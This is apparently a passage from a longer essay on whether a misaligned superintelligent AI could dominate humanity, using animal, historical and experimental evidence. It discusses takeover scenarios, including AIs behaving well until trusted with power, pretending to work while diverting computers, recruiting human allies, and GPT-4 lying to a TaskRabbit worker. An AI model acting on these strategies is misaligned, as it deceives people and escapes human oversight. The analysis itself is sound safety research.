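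Being needed gives animals narrower protection. Farmers need pollinators, so beekeepers breed honeybees and move hives to the fields that need them. The number of managed hives has grown since the 1960s, while many species of wild bee have declined. Some farmers also spray crops with insecticides that kill the bees they rely on, either because they don't know about the harm or because each farmer bears only a small part of it. A superintelligence that needed human labour could similarly look after its workers and neglect everyone else.

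Most wild animals are neither useful to people nor especially liked by them. They do well enough where people want nothing from their habitat. Elsewhere, people harm them without intending to. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco, died out in the early 1940s after the city spread over them. Livestock now occupy more than a quarter of the world's land, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, and changes in land use are a main cause of the decline in biodiversity. In the Amazon, pasture covers about 70% of deforested land.

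*Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* estimates mammal losses in a dry forest region of Brazil. At 73 sites, the combined weight of medium-sized and large mammals has fallen by an average of 77% from what the land would once have supported. Of the 51 species in the study, 37 have disappeared from more than half of their former range. The sites with the most remaining mammals were in protected areas, which people had chosen to set aside.

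### Why people do not trade with ants

When someone suggests that an advanced AI might trade with humans, a common reply is that humans don't trade with ants. People who say this assume that ants have nothing to offer, and that humans could simply take anything ants did have to offer. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) disputes both assumptions. She argues that ants could do a great deal of valuable work, and that the main reason people don't hire them is that people and ants can't communicate.

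Ants could clear buildup from pipes, clean the outsides of skyscrapers and carry glue to cracks people can't reach. They could look for smoke or leaks inside walls, tunnel a path for a pipe without tearing up the garden, and spy. Killing ants wouldn't get people any of this. Robbery works when the victim has goods to take, but most of what ants could offer is skilled work that they would have to do themselves.

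Grace also estimates the cost of paying ants. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar. She raises this to $5 to attract them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip the carcass of a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, in about three weeks, which is roughly 70 grams a day. She guesses that a small cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs a day, so the colony could keep the cafeteria floor clean for $5 a day.

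She quotes $35 an hour for a human cleaner, so $5 would also buy about eight and a half minutes of human sweeping, which might be enough for a small cafeteria. But she chose floors as one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage, and ants would be worth much more working inside a pipe.

If people could make even a very simple agreement with the ants in a kitchen, such as a plate of honey in the garden if they left at once, both sides would gain. An AI could communicate with humans far better than people can with ants. It might have thoughts that no human could follow, but it wouldn't need to explain them to say what it wanted and what it would give in return.

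Honeyguides support Grace's view that communication can make trade possible across a large gap in intelligence. In parts of Africa, honey hunters call to these wild birds, which lead them to bees' nests. The hunters take the honey, and the birds eat the wax that is left. The hunters don't own or train the birds. But the arrangement lasts only while people want wild honey enough to look for it, and it tends to fade where they can buy sugar.

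Domesticated animals are harder to reconcile with Grace's argument. People communicate with horses and dogs much better than with ants, and they have mostly used this ability to give orders. Horses that understood their drivers were more useful than those that didn't, but they had no say over their feed or hours, and tractors replaced them despite their training. She could answer that a horse can't make or keep a contract, while a human can. That difference makes a bargain possible, but it doesn't give the stronger side a reason to prefer bargaining to giving orders.

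Grace concedes that ants can do many things humans can't, whereas AI systems will probably eventually be able to do everything humans do. Humans would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to humans. She adds that this might happen well after AI becomes very powerful, so people could have niche jobs for a while. Even an unskilled creature can sometimes be worth paying to move out of the way.

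Moving out of the way is probably the most relevant of her examples to a superintelligence, because it doesn't require humans to be good at anything. An AI that wanted a valley might find it easier to pay the inhabitants to leave than to fight them. But it would have no reason to pay more than it would take to remove them by force, and that amount would fall as the AI grew stronger. If it wanted every valley, the inhabitants would also have nowhere to go.

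### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Some argue, by analogy with evolutionary biology, that a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them. They claim that powerful agents with different goals usually settle into one of these three relationships and rarely destroy or subjugate one another.

Cooperation that benefits both sides is called mutualism. Humans feed their gut bacteria, which help them digest food. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys and leave the young ones alone, apparently because hunting rodents is easier near the monkeys. Avoidance is more common where each side can hurt the other. Swimmers move away from jellyfish, although humans could probably kill enormous numbers of them if they cared enough to. Indifference is the most common relationship, since people have no conscious dealings with most species, including nearly all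 plankton.

Defenders of this view argue that, without knowing an AI's goals, we have no reason to expect superintelligence to make it more likely to destroy humans than to avoid them or cooperate with them. Greater ability would make all three easier. For example, an AI that needed energy could seize power stations, or it could invent a better source and leave the power stations alone.

The record with whales and land mammals is less reassuring. Steamships and explosive harpoons let whalers catch blue and fin whales, which had been too fast for rowing boats. People didn't need whale oil in the twentieth century, but hunting whales was profitable and the whales could barely fight back. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that the total weight of wild marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, despite a moderate recovery in recent decades. People's greater ability made it easier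 both to kill whales and to spare them, but it also made killing them profitable. Much of the recovery followed a ban on commercial whaling, which countries adopted partly because people had come to care about whales.

The total weight of wild land mammals has fallen by roughly 85% over the past 100,000 years, according to Our World in Data. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* describes estimates for such early periods as very uncertain, so the exact percentage is unreliable. Still, humans have sometimes chosen to eliminate animals they could have avoided. The English and Scots exterminated their wolves, and American ranchers and government hunters killed nearly all the wolves in the lower 48 states.

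Most species have escaped this fate, but counting species makes the record look better than it is, because most live where people have little reason to go or are too small for people to notice. Humans live on the planet's most convenient land, near power stations, mines and ports, so animals whose land became farmland are a closer comparison than plankton. Defenders of the argument accept that indifference can be destructive when the stronger side wants the place where the weaker side lives, as in rainforests. How often that would happen with an AI depends on how much the AI wanted, which can't be inferred from the average over all species.

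A species can also survive a disaster that kills most of its members. Only about 2% of marine mammal species have gone extinct since the 1850s, even though most of the total weight of marine mammals has disappeared. Humanity would survive a loss on that scale as a species, but more than five billion people would be dead.

### How far the comparison applies

Humans have several advantages that animals never had. People train AI systems, so they have a chance to make them care about humans. That control is incomplete, because training searches for a network that performs well and doesn't let developers write its goals directly. People can also foresee the danger, as horses could not when tractors replaced them. They can refuse to build a machine, limit what it controls or negotiate with it while it still relies on them.

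An AI would probably also lack the main motive for livestock farming. People breed billions of animals in confinement for meat, milk and eggs, which a machine does not eat.

Other differences make the human position worse. People and animals both need breathable air, fresh water and living soil, which has limited how much people can harm other species without harming themselves. Someone who poisons a river to kill its fish, for example, may lose their own drinking water. Machines would have no direct need for air, water or soil, and oxygen and damp corrode their parts. They might therefore leave for space, as Stock suggests, but if they stayed, they would have less reason than people to keep the planet habitable.

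Human sympathy for animals also has an evolutionary history that machines don't share. People descend from mammals that cared for helpless young, and readily extend some of that care to puppies and kittens. An AI would have to get any such sympathy from its training.

Finally, people are slow to find substitutes for animals. They domesticated horses several thousand years before they built tractors, and nobody can yet build an artificial bee worth buying. The animals people still need have survived partly because human engineering is limited. A superintelligence would presumably be better at engineering, so humans could not count on staying useful to it for nearly as long as horses stayed useful to people.

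## What human history shows about intelligence and power

People's dominance over animals is also the usual starting point for the claim that intelligence would give an AI power. The argument is that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than humans would dominate humans. Bostrom's version, in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), is that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and the fate of people would likewise depend on a machine that surpassed them.

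The argument relies on the idea that individual intelligence made humans powerful, but the timing makes this doubtful. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, farming about 12,000 years ago and useful steam engines about 300 years ago. Human brains didn't grow over that period, so brains alone can't explain why people can now dam rivers and split atoms. If human power also depends on something else, a very intelligent machine might lack it.

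### Explorers, apes and small children

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that the difference was cumulative culture. Each generation learns techniques from the last and adds a little, until people use methods that no individual could have invented. He supports this with cases of intelligent, well-equipped explorers who had to survive in places their own culture had not prepared them for.

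In 1845 Sir John Franklin led two British ships into the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped them near King William Island, the crews eventually abandoned them, and all 129 men died, some after resorting to cannibalism. Inuit families had lived in the area for generations, hunting seals through holes in the ice and building houses out of snow. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and his crew came through both winters. (Amundsen had only six companions, though, and the island might not have fed more than a hundred men however much they knew.)

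Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate cakes made from nardoo, a fern, so the explorers gathered and ate it too. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that limited the harm, but the explorers skipped some of the steps and grew weaker even though they were eating plenty. Burke and Wills died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Nobody in 1861 knew what a vitamin was, so the explorers couldn't have worked out the right method from what they knew.

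In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, who could talk but had not yet been to school. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools, and the social tasks involved following someone's gaze, understanding gestures and copying the solution to a puzzle.

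| Average score | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children were no better than chimpanzees at dealing with objects, but they were about twice as good at dealing with people. The social tasks favored the children because a human gave all the gestures and demonstrations. Human adults also far surpass chimpanzees at physical tasks. Still, the results suggest that people start out unusually good at learning from others and acquire much of their other ability that way.

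In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) uses this history to argue against the inference that a more intelligent AI would dominate humans because intelligence made humans dominant. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's advantages came from the intelligence of the many people who lived between Alice and him. He also benefits from banks, telephones and laws that help millions of strangers work together.

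Grace concludes that without access to human culture, a machine only as intelligent as one human would do little better than Alice. But current AI systems don't start like Alice, because developers train them on a large share of everything people have written. Some knowledge isn't in writing, such as the habits of an experienced machinist or the design decisions built into a factory, but an AI that could work alongside people might pick up much of that too. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at both absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating. If so, the history of culture changes the explanation of human dominance but doesn't make AI dominance less likely.

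This history suggests that an AI would need more than intelligence to gain power. Intelligence matters, since learning from others is itself a mental ability, but it brings power through access to knowledge, tools and other people's cooperation. Franklin's crews were intelligent and had the best ships of their day, but they died because they lacked local knowledge and help from local people.

### Ability and leadership among people

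If intelligence alone brought power, the most intelligent people would hold the most powerful jobs. Sweden has unusually good data on this because nearly every young man there used to take ability tests before military service. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) matched those test results for more than a million men with records of who later ran a company.

The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, an IQ of about 114. On a measure that combined cognitive ability with height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and emotional stability, he was in the top 5%. But male managers who had better combinations of these traits and never ran a large company outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than a hundred to one. This is partly because there are few such jobs, but if cognitive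 ability were decisive, those jobs would go to people much nearer the top of the range.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same tests to study Swedish politicians. They scored higher on average than the people they represented, and the average rose with the level of office, from local councillors to members of parliament. Politicians also scored higher than others from the same families, so the difference wasn't simply due to a privileged upbringing. Ability seems to help people gain office, but the scores of politicians and other citizens overlap a great deal.

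Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She also notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. These comparisons reflect people's preferences more than the Swedish data do, since many of the most able people would rather do mathematics than run a government ministry.

The Swedish studies compare only humans with other humans. A trait can matter a great deal and still be a poor predictor of success among people who all have plenty of it. In professional basketball, for example, the tallest players aren't always the best scorers, but a team of average height would lose badly. The men in the Swedish data all spoke a language and could use the same schools and libraries, so their careers can't show what would happen if one competitor differed from the rest as much as an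 adult differs from a toddler.

Grace answers that the range of human ability is wide. In chess, the gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 points on the Elo scale, which predicts results from differences in rating. By rough estimates, amateurs are only 400 to 2,800 points better than someone moving at random. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. Human performance does vary a lot, but much of the gap between an amateur and a champion comes from years of practice, so it is a poor measure of how much innate ability varies.

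Other people can also restrain an intelligent person in ways that might not work on an AI. Hobbes argued that weaker people can combine against the strongest, and they can do the same against the cleverest. A brilliant general still needs soldiers, and he can't make a thousand copies of himself to replace those who refuse. So the modest careers of most brilliant people are partly evidence of how well groups can restrain individuals.

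### Conquest by small forces

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, looked for cases where a small group overcame a much larger one. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, he argues that a small advantage in technology and cunning can be enough to conquer a large part of the world.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and tried to rule through him. The inhabitants drove the Spaniards out in 1520, but Cortés returned the next year and took the city with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Francisco Pizarro entered the much larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor in an ambush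 and gave orders through him.

Kokotajlo's final case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed this plan by 1513, but Afonso failed to capture Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, that year. He did take Goa and Malacca, and Portugal kept both for more than a century.

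Kokotajlo doubts that weapons explain these victories. He argues that if 500 local warriors had been given all of Cortés's equipment and trained to use it, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. He thinks the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of this kind of conquest and their opponents did not. An AI might get the same advantage from superior intelligence. He imagines a war in which one human faction takes advice from AI and wins, then finds that the advisers have become the real rulers.

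Historians usually give more weight to disease and local allies than to Spanish cunning. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), argues that epidemics and divisions among the native peoples explain much of the Spanish victory, and that tactics often credited to Cortés's genius, such as taking a ruler hostage, were routine for Spaniards in the Americas. Only about one in a hundred attackers in the final assault on Tenochtitlan was Spanish. The people of Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state, had long been at war with the Aztecs and could reasonably see the Spaniards as auxiliaries in that war. Spaniards wrote most of the early accounts. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that these accounts present the conquest as a just war and treat the native people as childlike, so they are a poor basis for judging which side was more cunning.

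The order of events in Mexico supports the argument about disease. Cortés captured the emperor before smallpox reached the capital, but he couldn't hold the city. The epidemic arrived after the Spaniards had fled, and it killed the new emperor and a large part of the population. Cortés then besieged a city that had lost many of its commanders. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's other sons had just fought a civil war over the throne.

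When readers raised this objection, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the qualification after reading three history books, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says his overall opinion hasn't changed. His best reply is that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic. Disease also killed many of Cortés's allies, and even a terrible epidemic would have left the Aztecs with far more than 500 soldiers. But a state that has just lost its ruler and generals may be weakened much more than its death toll suggests.

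Kokotajlo also says that the conquerors had few failures. There were some notable ones, however. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men, wandered for three years and died without conquering anything. These expeditions had steel, horses and plenty of experience, but they found no central government to capture and few local allies. Henrich includes Narváez's men among his examples of starving explorers.

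The conquests therefore show that a small force can take over a much larger society by exploiting that society's divisions and institutions. This is relevant to AI because modern societies are divided, and an AI could offer valuable help to one side. But nobody has good reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. The conquests show what experience, weapons and allies can do, and Kokotajlo has to assume that intelligence could do the same. The Spaniards also arrived with bodies, swords and ships, while an AI might have to get its physical means from the people it was trying to overpower.

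### Reasons to expect delay

Several arguments against AI dominance are mainly about how quickly it could happen. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, worked on it. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann therefore shouldn't be able to invent better weapons than a whole society could. At most, it would make one large project noticeably easier.

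She allows for exceptions in fields where results depend on the few most able people. If no mathematician can solve a problem, neither can all of them together, so the first AI to solve it has surpassed the whole profession, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. But building a weapon or an industry takes many kinds of work at once, so a single genius has much less of an advantage there.

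Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offers an answer to this in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes an AI that can do anything a person can do from a computer and no more, so his argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same computers to run a great many copies.

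Some illustrative numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year. The number of copies that could run for a year is then

10³⁰ ÷ (3 × 10²¹) ≈ 300 million

Karnofsky estimates, based on a report by Cotra, that several hundred million copies of the AI could run. That is more than a thousand times Google's workforce and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the ones they had. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine several hundred million skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

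Karnofsky's scenario is the best reply to Grace's point about the Manhattan Project, because hundreds of millions of AI workers are a society. It also fits Henrich's account of human power well. The AIs are dangerous because they are numerous, share what they learn and work together, though none of them is a genius. Grace accepts that AI systems equal to a million human civilisations could probably take over, but she considers it an open question how much AI labour there will be and how much of it would go towards seizing power.

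Numbers don't guarantee power either. In 1900, Britain had about 40 million people and ruled nearly 300 million in India, who had neither a united government nor equal access to modern weapons. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs share an aim and coordinate against humans. He shows what they could do in that case and leaves why it would happen to other essays. Copies of one system might cooperate easily, but they might also share blind spots, and at first they would all run on computers that people could switch off.

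Research also takes time because it involves more than thinking. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) explains that nobody can learn how a cell ages just by reading everything already published about it. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because metabolism can't be hurried. Physicists a thousand times cleverer would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a particle collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave things out, and someone still has to check them against reality.

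Kelly is right that a superintelligence couldn't deduce biology from a library. He accepts that AI can speed science up, so the disagreement is about how much. A better scientist chooses more informative experiments and learns more from each result. Hundreds of millions of scientists could also run many experiments at once, if they had enough laboratories. Some research, including much work on AI itself, is done entirely on computers, so it isn't limited by how fast cells grow. An AI might not need new science to gain power, since Cortés gained it with technology his society already had.

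Even if the obstacles Kelly describes slowed an AI down by decades, the AI wouldn't necessarily stay weak. The delay would matter because it would give people time to study early systems, learn from failures and decide what to let machines control.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also expect slow change. In their 2025 essay and their newsletter, both titled AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI affects the world when people put it to use, which happens much more slowly than progress in the laboratory. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn new habits, and organisations and laws have to adapt. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. In a set of slides, Narayanan compares AI with the internet, which took decades to change most office work.

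Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that self-improving AI systems would escape these limits, because an AI can't remove an outside obstacle by improving its own design. This argument is persuasive about hospitals and courts, which can refuse to change for a long time, but less so about an AI that acts without waiting for anyone to adopt it, as present systems have sometimes done when they broke into computers. They also limit their claim to the foreseeable future. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have planned for factories but not for computers, and say they don't know what would come after the world they describe.

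### Reasons to think AI might never dominate

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the word "intelligence" blurs the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change one's environment (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Humans today can alter the climate although they are biologically almost the same as their Stone Age ancestors, because they have better tools and knowledge. In their view, AI is another such tool, so as long as people control it, a more capable machine gives its users more power. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control.

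The distinction between capability and power exposes a missing step in the power claim. An AI that can design a bridge can't build one unless somebody gives it money, workers or machines. But capability can also be a way of getting power that nobody intended to grant, as when a skilled burglar gets in without a key. The distinction therefore can't settle whether people would keep control of very capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor say that controlling AI doesn't seem especially hard, even without giving it the right goals, but they base this mainly on how people have managed other technologies, none of which could plan to evade control.

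Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objects that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of how well it can be done. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that biology doesn't fix human ability, because better data and tools, including AI, keep raising it. They think good forecasters already make close to the fewest errors possible, whereas in chess, enormous amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage.

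Even if they are right, an AI might not need superhuman forecasting or persuasion. Few people forecast as well as the best teams, but every copy of an AI could. An AI that wanted human helpers could also appeal to their interests, by paying them well or promising them a share of whatever it won. The Tlaxcalans who fought beside Cortés saw the alliance as serving their own interests.

Some limits on forecasting apply to any mind. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, it grows about a thousandfold in 20 days, so measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Measurements a million times as accurate would extend it by about 40. In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors grow fastest, so better measurements would help even less. Grace writes that AI probably couldn't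 forecast the weather much further ahead than people do, and suggests that human behaviour may be similar, so that AI's schemes could be only slightly more complicated than people's before uncertainty ruined them.

This limit on prediction makes stories in which a machine foresees every human move implausible. But an agent can succeed without seeing far ahead. A ship's captain can't predict next month's weather but can still cross an ocean by adjusting course as conditions change. Chaos would also limit an AI's opponents, so the AI would only have to react better than they did, and it could choose plans that work in many possible futures.

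Chess has inspired objections to the idea that a superintelligence would always win. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives the program Stockfish an Elo rating of 3545 and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, 2839. By the usual formula, Carlsen would score less than 2% against it, though this is a rough comparison because the ratings come from different pools of players. But chess players can see the whole board and calculate many moves ahead. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that calculating ahead like this fails for most problems people face, because the world is more complex than chess and people often have to decide with limited information.

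The other objection is that skill can't rescue a hopeless position. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, a superintelligent chess player has only its king and pawns, and an ordinary player with a full set beats it easily. Chess programs can defeat strong human players after giving up a knight at the start, so skill can make up for some lost material. How much it can make up for outside chess is unknown. An AI would also have little reason to start a fight from a losing position, and could behave well until people had given it more power.

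That reply depends on people giving AI more resources, which Grace considers far from certain. She points out that intelligence is only one of many advantages. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty matter too, and AI systems begin without them. They don't normally own property or keep wages, and people may distrust them because nobody can fully check their motives. Grace sees no reason to assume that a more intelligent party will gradually gain control over one with more resources. People can also use AI tools themselves, so an independent AI should be compared with humans using the best tools available.

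Grace adds that the usual argument for AI takeover seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to corporations. A large company pursues goals that differ from humanity's, and it can do things no individual could. Companies cause plenty of harm, but they haven't taken over the world. She acknowledges that companies, unlike AI systems, consist of people who can resist or report what their employer does. A company run entirely by copies of one AI wouldn't have that restraint.

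Without money, machinery or rights, an AI might remain harmless however clever it was, but only if people kept withholding them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini list three ways AI systems might gain power. They might be far more capable than humans at the relevant tasks, they might be very numerous, or people might hand them power because they are useful, as an army might by letting AI fly its drones. None of these requires intelligence to be a single quantity, which answers Kelly's complaint that nobody can rank a parrot, a squirrel and an octopus on one scale.

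Karnofsky predicts in Cold Takes that people will do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, simply because it is profitable. He expects companies to run huge numbers of AIs, put them in charge of robots and consult them on important decisions. If the AIs wanted to avoid being shut down, they could recruit human allies to rent servers in their own names, or pretend to do their assigned work while using a company's computers for something else. He doesn't think rivalry between companies or states would help if AIs on every side were willing to cooperate.

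Karnofsky's scenario is speculative, and it would fail if people kept AI systems away from money and machinery or if the systems didn't share a goal. But it shows why we can't settle the objections based on resources by looking at what AI owns now. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe could lead firms to give AI access to bank accounts and factories, even if they would all be safer withholding it.

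## What AI systems have achieved without bodies

People have already given AI systems credit cards, employees and laboratory equipment, mostly as experiments, so there is some evidence of what software can do with them. Software can change the physical world by persuading people to act, paying them to act, breaking into computer systems, or operating machines that someone has connected to it. If Anyone Builds It's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, covers all these routes and compares an AI on a server to crime bosses who have run their empires from prison. The comparison is fair in that neither needs to move about freely, but an AI would have to acquire the money, followers and frightening reputation that a crime boss already has when he arrives in prison.

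### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of AI persuasion so far. Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

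The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they thought they could argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
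|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but they still lost. The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true.

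The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from producing a lot of argument quickly, and it shows no sign of special insight into people's minds. This advantage is just as useful to an AI, because outside an experiment it doesn't have to write slowly.

The last experiment measured behaviour. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to an AI, and others to a fundraiser from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7.

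Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An AI that needed someone's help for years couldn't rely on one persuasive conversation, but it could keep talking to them.

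These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuasion. But their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving a few pence of an unexpected bonus to a children's charity barely harms the giver. The participants were also paid to talk with partners they didn't know. People who can leave the conversation or ask a trusted friend may be harder to persuade.

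Longer contact with a model can make users attached to it, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. According to If Anyone Builds It, users demanded it back in large numbers, although the model had only flattered people out of habit and had not been trying to recruit supporters. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. So users can make a company reverse a decision to switch off a model, even if the model never planned for them to do so. But OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

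### Paying and organising people

People will do things for money without changing their opinions. In a safety test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to run errands, and asked for help with a visual puzzle designed to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had to operate the website on the model's behalf. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, AI agents can post errands for people without someone operating the site for them. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions by itself, such as sending emails and placing orders. The service shows that an agent can advertise for help, but not that it can manage a difficult project that way.

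AI agents have also brought people together in public. In 2025, a group of agents wrote an interactive story and invited people to hear it in a San Francisco park. Twenty-three came, and a human volunteer hosted the event. If Anyone Builds It also mentions a larger gathering, in which hundreds of people turned up for a nonexistent Halloween parade. This happened in Dublin in 2024, after a website listed the parade. People ran the website and used AI to help write its listings, so the incident is stronger evidence of how readily people act on false information than of AI's ability to organise a crowd.

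The longest-running evidence comes from AI-run shops. In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, in partnership with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The model, nicknamed Claudius, lost money and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Employees also talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss.

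For a second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs made several changes, including giving Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash to set targets and impose discipline. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop began to make money, though the boss managed erratically and the two AIs drifted into discussing "eternal transcendence". A similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal* did worse. Reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

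Andon Labs then moved from vending machines to premises with human staff in about a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company's founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month. They gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Luna chose the stock, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants, hired people and commissioned a mural. In August 2026 it decided to dismiss one of its employees (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*).

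The shop has done badly as a business. In April, Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) repeated a claim that it was profitable, but according to Slashdot, a reporter who visited in September found no customers and heavy losses. The original $100,000 would cover about 13 months of rent alone.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm that April. An agent called Mona set the menu, negotiated with suppliers, filed the forms for Swedish food permits and tax registration, and hired the one person who works there. According to Business Today, Mona runs about every half hour to deal with emails and decisions, so it is usually inactive when a customer walks in. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the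 AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

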